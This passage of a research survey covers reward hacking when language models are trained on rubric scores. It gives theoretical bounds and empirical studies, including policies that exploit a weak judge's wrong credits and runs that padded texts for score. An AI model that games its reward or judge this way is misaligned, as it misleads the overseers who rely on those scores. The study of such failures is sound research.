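Laidlaw and colleagues show that a correlation on the base model's texts gives a guarantee that weakens as the policy moves away from the base model. They measure this movement by the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. Let L be a text's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base model. The χ² divergence is the average of (L − 1)² over the base model's texts.

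A simple version of the guarantee takes three steps.

1. Rescale the joint objective and the target so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base model's texts. Call the results s and u, and their correlation r. Then u = rs + e, where the error e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with s.
2. On the policy's texts, the average of u is r times the average of s, plus the average of e. Since s and u average zero on the base model's texts, their averages on the policy's texts are the gains from training.
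3. The policy's average of e equals the base model's average of (L − 1)e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most √χ² × √(1 − r²).

Therefore

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where the proxy gain is the gain in the joint objective. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a slightly different bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper one by replacing √χ² with √(χ² − (proxy gain)²). The table shows all three for a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2.

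| Correlation | Simple bound | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu, Sun and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.28 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| 0.6 | −0.53 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

If the score rises by one standard deviation, the target is certain to improve when their correlation is 0.9, but in the worst case it could decline when the correlation is 0.6. If the errors are unrelated to the changes that training makes, the target improves by 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations respectively.

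We can apply the sharper bound when a developer samples n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. In this case, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the base model's scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed gains in the target are as follows.

| Drafts | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | +0.45 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | +0.72 | +0.24 |
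| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | +0.70 | −0.57 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −0.10 | −2.65 |

A correlation of 0.6 is enough to choose safely among four drafts but not among 16, and even 0.9 isn't enough for 64. In the worst case, the target follows the score over most of its range but falls among the very highest scores, where the chosen drafts come from. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result of rubric training depends on how accurate the score is among high-quality answers, rather than on its overall agreement with the target. A developer should therefore check the highest-scoring texts as well as typical ones.

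Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence rather than KL divergence, because KL grows with the logarithm of L and so stays small even when a policy makes a very rare text common. In the example of the summary that fools the judge, the best policy at β = 0.05 has a KL divergence of only 1.6 from the base model, but a χ² divergence of about 3,260.

They tested this in five settings. In one, they trained a chat model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. In all five, the two rewards were correlated on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy without a penalty left the true reward lower than before training. For the chat model, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty, but the difference between the two penalties was well within the variation between runs.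 However, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng instead trained policies against the worst target compatible with an assumed correlation. One version also assumed that the target was a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, as in a rubric with uncertain weights. In simulations of traffic and a pandemic, this version held up best against bad weights on the known features. Its performance declined when the evaluation included features missing from the list, while the version without the assumption lost little.

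### When a missing property competes for space

A property missing from the sum is most at risk when it uses up something that the listed properties need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a set of attributes that share a limited resource. Increasing any attribute raises the target but uses more of the resource. The optimised score rises with the listed attributes and does not depend on the others.

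If optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a listed attribute and raise the score, so the state would not be final.

In a text, the resource could be words. Suppose a 100-word summary covers four topics, and the value of each topic is the square root of the number of words devoted to it. The score counts the main result and the trial design but leaves out side effects and the limits of the evidence.

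| Words on each listed topic | Words on each unlisted topic | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the target first improves and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same mathematics to a content recommendation system, where the attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The target eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the score.

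They also give conditions under which the target can fall below any level at all. It is sufficient that the following hold:

- the target and the use of the resource are both sums over the attributes;
- each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to its cost, and this ratio tends to zero;
- the cost of a further unit never drops below some positive amount;
- some unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

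Only part of this model fits text generation. Length limits make properties compete for space, and extra words on one topic usually bring diminishing returns. But a summary's value usually can't fall below some minimum, so the loss is limited. Yes-or-no criteria also add no more reward once the text meets them. If a summary meets all four migraine criteria in 99 words, dropping the sentence about side effects won't raise its score. The pressure to drop such content continues if the rubric is so long that no answer meets all of it, or if the judge rates answers on a scale and the policy can always raise its rating a little further.

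A possible remedy in this model is to change the list during optimisation. In the example, an extra word is worth most on the topics with the fewest words, so the developer should reward the two short topics until every topic has 25 words, then stop or list different topics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the score are real improvements if the list contains the attributes that currently matter most at the margin and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Repeating this with an updated list guarantees further gains, as long as the policy doesn't change too much between updates.

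### Why almost every score can be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. If a simplified score and the true task reward are unhackable, the score never ranks a policy above one that does better on the task.

Their introductory example is a robot that cleans rooms, and it works like a rubric if we read "cleans the attic" as "meets the first criterion". Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 point each. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Omitting items is harmless here if together they are worth no more than any single item on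 the list. Weighting the rooms equally is also harmless if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the score that counts the attic and the bedroom, one policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and never clean any other room. Another might clean the attic 50% of the time and always clean the kitchen. The first has a higher average score (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower true value (0.6 against 1.5).

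Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the available policies include all small adjustments of some policy's probabilities, and neither reward is constant, then an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the available policies in the same order. For a policy that writes texts, this is because average scores are linear in the probabilities of the texts, and two non-constant linear functions that never move in opposite directions must be the same up to a positive scale and a constant. This is why the sum that ranked all three migraine summaries correctly could still give the wrong policy a higher score. Considering only policies with nearly the best score doesn't avoid the problem, because small adjustments are possible there too.

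For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues state that a non-constant, unhackable score with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line in the space of behaviour. Two policies always lie on one line, and any two rewards that each rank one above the other either agree completely or conflict. Choosing among a few trained models is a finite problem, so a simplified score can be safe for that choice even if it would be unsafe to train on.

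The assumptions fit text generation well. With a maximum length there are finitely many texts, and a language model normally gives every next token some probability and can adjust that probability slightly. But the conclusion is weak, because "hackable" means only that the score and the target disagree about which of some two policies is better. Training need not lead from the better policy to the worse one, and a tiny disagreement counts as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". The result rules out a perfect guarantee for any sum that isn't a rescaled copy of the target, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

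### Rare, very large errors

A score can also fail because of errors that are rare but extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the target plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

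Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion texts. If the policy raises their frequency to 1%, the average score goes up by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. The policy can therefore reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, yet the target hardly improves if it isn't heavy-tailed. If the error instead had an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

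Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the target without limit if the error and the target are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the target has no upper limit.

Their negative result can't apply literally to a weighted sum divided by its total weight, because such a score is never above 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.02, neither the average score nor the average target can move by more than 0.1. This limit rises to 0.5 at a divergence of 0.5, and from 2 upwards it no longer restricts the change. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward can also misstate the target when the real stakes have no such limit. A rubric misstates the target in this way if a dangerous false claim loses at most the points for one criterion.

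Heavy tails don't seem to explain most failures of learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two such models looked roughly normally distributed on most of the texts they sampled. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from its base model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

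They think the more likely cause is that errors depend on the target. The agreement can then break down even if errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, the target follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for texts within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a large random error. The highest scores then come from middling texts with large positive errors. The target never averages more than one standard deviation above the mean, however strictly we select. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1.) If the errors were independent of the target, this average would keep rising as selection became stricter. Judges could plausibly make errors like these, since an excellent or a terrible summary is easier to recognise than a mediocre one.

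### Rubric graders and fine-tuned graders in training

The theorems don't establish how quickly a real score fails. Ye and Benton (2026) measured this for two writing tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment to test a research proposal on AI alignment.

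A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each text and gave an overall score from 0 to 100, which was the target. Training directly on these scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum achievable, although they had to stop training there because the texts were becoming too similar.

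Ye and Benton then replaced the expert during training with a cheaper grader, a copy of the model in training. One kind of grader added up points for each item in a rubric, which the expert model wrote after seeing ten texts with critiques and scores from both itself and the cheaper grader. Ye and Benton generated 10 to 20 rubrics at a time and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. When the expert's scores on new texts fell, they stopped training, collected new critiques and rewrote the rubrics. They fine-tuned another kind of grader, which had no rubric, on thousands of the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it regularly on new texts.

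The table shows how much of the achievable gain each grader recovered, as measured by the expert.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions, no rubric | 8% | 39% |
| One rubric for all prompts, with updates | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | very little | none |
| Fine-tuned, fewer critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, more critiques | 100% | 100% |

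Rubrics helped with the stories, but for the plans they did no better than asking the same model for an overall score. In both tasks, nearly all the improvement came before or just after the first update. Most of the stories scored close to full marks on later rubrics, which left little to learn from. The poor results for separate rubrics are surprising because such rubrics have become common, but Ye and Benton wrote each one from only two to six graded examples and did not search for the best ones.

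The comparison doesn't show that adding up criteria was the problem, because the fine-tuned graders learned from far more critiques than a rubric could hold, and their model weights changed as well as their instructions. For the stories, the rubric runs used about 3,000 expert gradings, a fiftieth as many as direct training needed, mostly to choose rubrics and check for decline. The fine-tuned graders needed between a twentieth and a third as many gradings as direct training for the stories, and a tenth as many for the plans.

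The content of the critiques made a large difference. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores, on as many stories as the largest fine-tuning run used, began to fail within 200 training steps of every update. Graders that learned only from the critiques did as well as graders that learned from both. Perhaps the critiques teach a grader why a story is good, and those reasons still apply when the stories change.

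Agreement on the base model's texts is not enough, and the clearest evidence is a further experiment with the stories. Ye and Benton took fine-tuned graders from successive updates and used each to train the original model from the start. The graders agreed with the expert about equally well on texts close to the base model's, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed with the expert better. Training with the graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, while training with the one that had seen only the base model's stories did not.

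All these figures come from one or two runs per method, and the "expert" is a language model, Claude Opus. A full recovery means that the texts received scores from Claude Opus as high as direct training on those scores would have achieved. Human readers or researchers may prefer different texts.

### How far correlation predicts success

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict, before training on a grader, whether it would work. To calculate their measure, the *advantage correlation*, they take several texts for each prompt and compute each text's advantage under the cheap grader and under the expert. They then correlate the two within each prompt and average over prompts. Without the within-prompt comparison, a grader could seem to agree with the expert just by giving higher scores on prompts that lead to better texts.

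The reasoning behind the measure is simple. In a small training step, the probability of each text changes roughly in proportion to its advantage A under the cheap grader:

change in p(y) ≈ η × p(y) × A(y)

where η is the size of the step. The expert's average score therefore changes by about η times the average of A(y) × U(y), where U is the expert's score. Since advantages average zero within a prompt, this is positive if the two graders are positively correlated.

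The sharper bound of Liu, Sun and Zheng gives the same result. If probabilities change in exact proportion to the standardised score, χ² equals the square of the proxy gain, so the worst-case error term is zero and the true gain is r times the proxy gain. A small first step therefore improves the true score if the correlation is positive. After many steps the texts are different, so the correlation has to be measured again.

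The measure was useful for comparing similar graders. Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually recovered more of the gain. The correlation also fell during training, and faster for graders that were easier to exploit. But a reliable estimate took around 1,000 expert gradings. Few-shot graders, which see a few graded examples instead of a rubric, also failed sooner than rubrics, even when their correlation was high.

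In later rounds with rubrics, the expert's scores sometimes fell even though the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton also used the small-step approximation to predict the expert's scores over a whole run, but it mostly predicted increases, even when the scores fell. They suggest that losses can be much more abrupt than gains because a policy can suddenly start writing incoherent or far too long texts. For the rubric runs, they therefore relied on the expert's grades for about 100 new texts after every 50 training steps.

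## Does training on listed properties improve the text as a whole?

Ye and Benton's rubrics recovered at most about a third of the achievable gain, but several other groups report clear improvements over the untrained model. How much those improvements mean depends on how the researchers measured them. A higher score on a rubric similar to the one used in training shows that the training worked, but not that the texts serve their purpose better. Gains on a different kind of test are stronger evidence, and the strongest is people's comparisons of whole texts.

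### Early versions

Two earlier projects trained models on separate properties. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness in long answers to questions, and trained on their weighted sum. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built rewards from simple propositions about a reply, such as whether a refusal contains an apology. They added these to an overall helpfulness score, much as Glaese and colleagues had done for Sparrow. Shan and Shao credit this work with showing that rules in plain language can act directly as rewards for safety. Both teams chose the properties for a whole type of task, not for each prompt.

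### Instructions with many parts

Rubrics work well for detailed instructions, because the prompt states most of the criteria. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow such instructions. Their test has 1,645 conversations with human-written prompts and rubrics. One rubric, for a guide to hikes in the Ozarks, requires five to eight hikes in order of duration, each with a heading in a set format and one to three short paragraphs. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

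For training, a model fine-tuned on experts' rubrics wrote the criteria, and another model fine-tuned on experts' verdicts judged the answers. Fine-tuning raised the judge's agreement with people from 0.52 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Training raised the pass rate from 51.4% to 58.1%. The final test used a different judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, but the same kind of rubric. On MultiChallenge, another group's test of long conversations with its own rubrics, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, it rose from 89.9 to 90.0, although a model that starts that high has little room to improve.

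These results support listing properties, but not adding them up. The reward was 1 for an answer that met every criterion and 0 for any other answer. When He and colleagues instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the average pass rate was 53.6%, only 2.2 points above the untrained model. The pass rate rose from 51.0% to 64.4% for instructions spread over several turns, but fell from 60.7% to 49.8% for complex single instructions. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because an answer also had to meet every criterion to pass the test.

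Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, did train on a sum of verdicts. They took 402 single-turn prompts from the same collection and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 of them for five passes. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The decline was not reward hacking, because the training was meant to raise this score.

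The researchers tested the model every five steps on the other 81 prompts and reported the best result, which came halfway through training. The average score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion had risen from 21 to 30. The answers were also a third shorter, so the model hadn't gained points by writing more.

However, the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts on which they measured the gain. If training had no effect and the checkpoints' scores varied independently, the best of ten would still beat the untrained model by about 0.02, judging from the reported effect size. When a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded newly written answers, the gain was 0.023. Neither that gain nor the improvement on IFEval was statistically significant.

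The texts improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. A model can raise a weighted sum by fixing whatever is easiest to fix.

### A list compared with one overall score

Training on one overall score might work as well as training on a list of properties, so beating an untrained model doesn't show that the list helped. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of training with the same policy, Qwen2.5 7B, and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the scores on the physicians' rubrics.

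| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a list written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees a list written by physicians | 34.8% |

Training on the best list scored 12 points higher than training on an overall score from a judge given no help. But giving the judge only a reference answer gained 7.8 points, and using a list written without a reference answer gained 8.1. Lists and reference answers seem to be partial substitutes, since both give the judge information about what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest list significantly surpassed the reference answer, but the gap was only 0.3 points. The test also slightly favours lists because it uses a rubric.

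None of the rewards in the table is a sum. In the last three rows, the judge read the whole list, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. In a larger experiment, with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, Gunjal and colleagues compared this single rating with the weighted sum of separate verdicts. Training on either reward improved on the untrained model, but training on the single rating worked best overall. They conclude that fixed weighted sums give more control and are easier to interpret, but "can be brittle".

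The paper's best-known results therefore come from the single rating, not the sum. Compared with an unaided overall score, the single rating produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, so the 7% gain is evidence that does not depend on rubric scoring.

Importance labels didn't help. A model trained with them scored 37.2%, one trained without them scored 38.8%, and one trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Two apparently identical set-ups scored 35.9% and 37.2% in different experiments, so a difference of one or two points may be chance. These results fit Dawes's finding that the choice of properties matters more than their weights.

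*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) uses the list for more than the reward. Its method identifies the separate abilities that the criteria test, then gives extra help to the weaker ones. On scientific questions, the trained model scored up to 7.43 points above the untrained one and 7.60 above models trained without this structure. If both figures come from the same test, ordinary training did slightly worse than no training.

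*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a list with an overall score on a wider range of tests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model, then listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each item from 0 to 100.

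Training followed these steps:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote two answers to each instruction.
2. The larger model scored both answers from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times over, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, they averaged in its verdict too.
3. The weighted average over the items determined which answer was better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.
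4. They trained the policy with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

DPO needs to know only which answer is better, so the weighted sum only had to rank the two answers correctly.

The table compares this training with two alternatives. One used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The other used Skywork, a reward model that scores whole answers. InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer meets each requirement of an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers an answer to one by a version of GPT-4, with the rate adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

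| Source of the training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 72B, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 72B, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

With the same judge, the checklist beat the overall score on all four tests, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. It also won on IFEval, where programs check the answers, with 78.6 against 75.2. This is good evidence that a list can improve a judge's signal, though part of the advantage came from the programs. Without them, the FollowBench score was 73.8.

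The comparison with Skywork is less favourable to checklists than the paper's title suggests. Checklists did better on the two tests that resemble checklists, but Skywork did better on the two that measure overall preference. On AlpacaEval, Skywork added 5.3 points and checklists added 0.9. Checklist training was also less useful for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. On FollowBench, such a model scored 51.7 after checklist training and 55.8 after imitating ordinary chatbot conversations.

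Skywork was also better at predicting which of two existing answers a benchmark labels as preferred, with 89.9% accuracy against 80.7% on hard chat questions. But the model trained on Skywork's scores was worse at following detailed instructions. A score's accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor predictor of which score will train the better model, as Viswanathan and colleagues also point out.

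### Stories and search queries

Fewer of a good story's qualities can be written down in advance, but Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) still improved creative writing with rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 rubrics but only just over 5,000 training examples. One rubric, for a plain narrative style, rewards understated emotion, concrete details and natural speech, and penalises anything that sounds formulaic or preachy.

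The model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on a test of creative writing, from 75.7 to 80.1 on a broader writing test, and from 73.4 to 79.6 on a test of emotional intelligence. Language models, not people, graded the writing. The average over seven benchmarks rose by 5.2 points, but the largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades texts rather than how well it writes them. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points.

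The score on IFEval fell by 1.9 points. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar conflict during development, when training on strict instructions and open-ended creativity together often lowered overall performance. They called this a "seesaw effect" and dealt with it by training on strict instructions first. The reward was also more elaborate than a weighted sum. For example, failing a critical criterion could cancel the points for all the others.

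*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently compared the published model with the one it started from and confirmed both the gain and the loss. The trained model did better on several open-ended benchmarks, especially a newer version of Arena-Hard, and worse on IFEval and IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. The paper promotes a competing method, but its IFEval result agrees with the original finding.

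With search queries, researchers can measure the target itself, because a good query finds documents that contain the answer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite questions as queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

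- the query keeps the meaning of the question (weight 0.35);
- it names the important people, things or dates (0.25);
- it is specific (0.25);
- it is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. Before training, the researchers checked that these scores ranked good and bad queries in the order the experts preferred. They then combined the rubric score with a direct measure of the search results, giving the rubric 15%, 30% or 45% of the weight.

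On about 9,000 test questions, searching with the original question returned a document containing the answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time. A model trained on search results alone also scored 71.9%. With the rubric, the score was between 73.6% and 74.0% for all three weights. Another model then wrote answers from the documents, and two judge models graded them without seeing the rubric. With three documents per question, the average grade rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

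Bansal and colleagues don't count the rise in the rubric score as evidence, because training is bound to raise it. The gains outside the rubric are small, but they are hard to explain as exploitation of the judge, since they also appear in the search results and the two other judges' assessments. The rubric, an indirect measure, improved what the direct measure already rewarded. This benefit must have come mostly from which queries the rubric favoured. The rubric may also have helped by breaking ties, from which GRPO learns nothing, but the share of groups with differing rewards rose only from 41% to 44%.

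### Research plans judged by experts

Only one of these projects had people compare whole texts after training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B at Meta to write research plans. Carrying out a plan to test it is slow and expensive, and in medicine it can be unethical, so a score for the plan itself would be valuable.

The criteria came from published papers. For each paper, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and drafted 15 features that a valid plan must have. A second model kept the best ten. One task is to design a system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements from the task, such as full automation. Others require features found in the paper's solution but not in the task, such as a rule for when to stop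 revising.

The judge was a copy of the untrained model. Judging a plan was easier than writing one because the judge could see the criteria and the policy could not. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part followed all seven general guidelines, which include being specific, well justified and cheap enough. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans above a length limit.

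Specialists in machine learning then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals, a statistically significant margin, and found its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84% of the criteria. For medical papers and recent preprints in other fields, a panel of leading language models graded the plans with rubrics and found relative gains of 12% to 22%. Those gains are weaker evidence than the experts' preferences because the reward used the same kind of rubric.

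The experts judged the plans without seeing them carried out, so a plan that looks better might still fail. They also compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Ye and Benton did compare rubrics with an overall score for research plans, and found no advantage for rubrics. The sources of the criteria may explain part of the difference. Ye and Benton drew their rubrics from critiques of a few plans, while Goel and colleagues drew theirs from papers whose researchers had already solved the problem.

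### What the successes share

The table shows where each project's criteria came from and its result on a test that did not use a rubric like the one in training. Results are compared with the untrained model unless the last column lists another baseline.

| Project | Task | Source of criteria | Test outside the rubric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medicine and science | Reference answers | Multiple-choice questions | Up to 7% better than an overall score |
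| Viswanathan and colleagues | Instructions | Flaws in sample answers | Overall preferences of a judge model | 0.9 and 5.6 points better |
| He and colleagues | Instructions | Model trained on experts' rubrics | Checks by programs | 0.1 points better |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Instructions | Experts | Checks by programs | No significant change |
| Huang and colleagues | Writing and conversation | Experts and language models | Seven benchmarks | 5.2 points better on average |
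| Bansal and colleagues | Search queries | Experts' explanations | Search results | About 2 points better |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | Published papers | Experts' preferences | Preferred for 70% of goals |

Most of these tasks have requirements that someone can state before seeing any answer. An instruction lists its own conditions, a medical question has facts that a good reply must include, and a research goal has constraints. Stories are the exception. For them, the researchers needed a very large collection of rubrics, tested each set before using it, and went beyond a weighted sum.

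The successful lists usually contained information that the judge would otherwise have lacked, such as a correct answer, a published solution or typical mistakes. Lists without such information did worse. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list applied to every prompt was less effective than prompt-specific lists. When Viswanathan and colleagues showed the checklist writer only the instruction, without sample answers, the trained model scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3, and its IFEval average was slightly below that of the untrained model.

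Most of the training runs were short or tightly controlled. Huang and colleagues used about 5,000 examples, Viswanathan and colleagues made two passes through their data, and Bansal and colleagues made one, with a KL penalty. Rao and Callison-Burch had the smallest set of prompts and repeated it most often, and their score began to fall after the third pass. In four of the seven projects, early runs exploited the score by producing longer texts or in other ways, so the published results come from runs made after the researchers added a criterion or a length limit.

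Gains tend to be smaller on tests that differ more from the training rubric. He and colleagues reported gains of 6.7 points on their own test, 2.9 on another group's rubrics and 0.1 on checks by programs. Gunjal and colleagues reported gains of up to 31% on a medical rubric and 7% on multiple-choice questions. The scales differ and some tests leave little room for improvement, so these figures don't measure how much of a rubric gain is real. But a developer who looked only at the training rubric would have expected larger gains than the other tests showed. People compared whole texts only for the research plans, and none of the seven projects had people compare a model trained on a list of properties with one trained on an overall score.

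## What happens to properties that are missing or misjudged?

The gains from rubric training shrink on tests that differ from the training rubric, likely because the judge credits texts that fail a criterion or because the texts get worse in ways that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated these two causes using better judges. They looked for misjudged properties by having the judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, and for missing properties by having them compare answers without the rubric.

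### Criteria that the judge wrongly credits

Qwen2.5 7B was trained four times, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

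Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

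This share could rise simply because real improvements run out while the judge's mistakes continue, but the medical answers did get worse. The panel's average score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. HealthBench scores, which came from another judge, rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. When the strong judge was used in training, the HealthBench score was 0.316 at step 450, close to its peak. So the model lost part of a real gain by exploiting the weak judge, but it still ended up better than before training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

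The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, with passes and fails weighted equally. The strong judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts as well as the panel's members did, some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

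GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into three kinds. The table gives an example of each kind, using the migraine summary.

| Judging error | Share | Criterion | Summary that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | States the fall in migraine days with the tablet and with the dummy | Gives only the fall with the tablet |
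| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says the trial can't show long-term safety | Says only that the trial lasted 12 weeks |
| Accepting related content for a precise claim | 29.4% | States that 24 people on the tablet felt sick | Says that the tablet can have side effects |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A third of the errors occurred when a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two should help, although the developer would then have to divide the weight between them.

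### Making wrong credits harder to exploit

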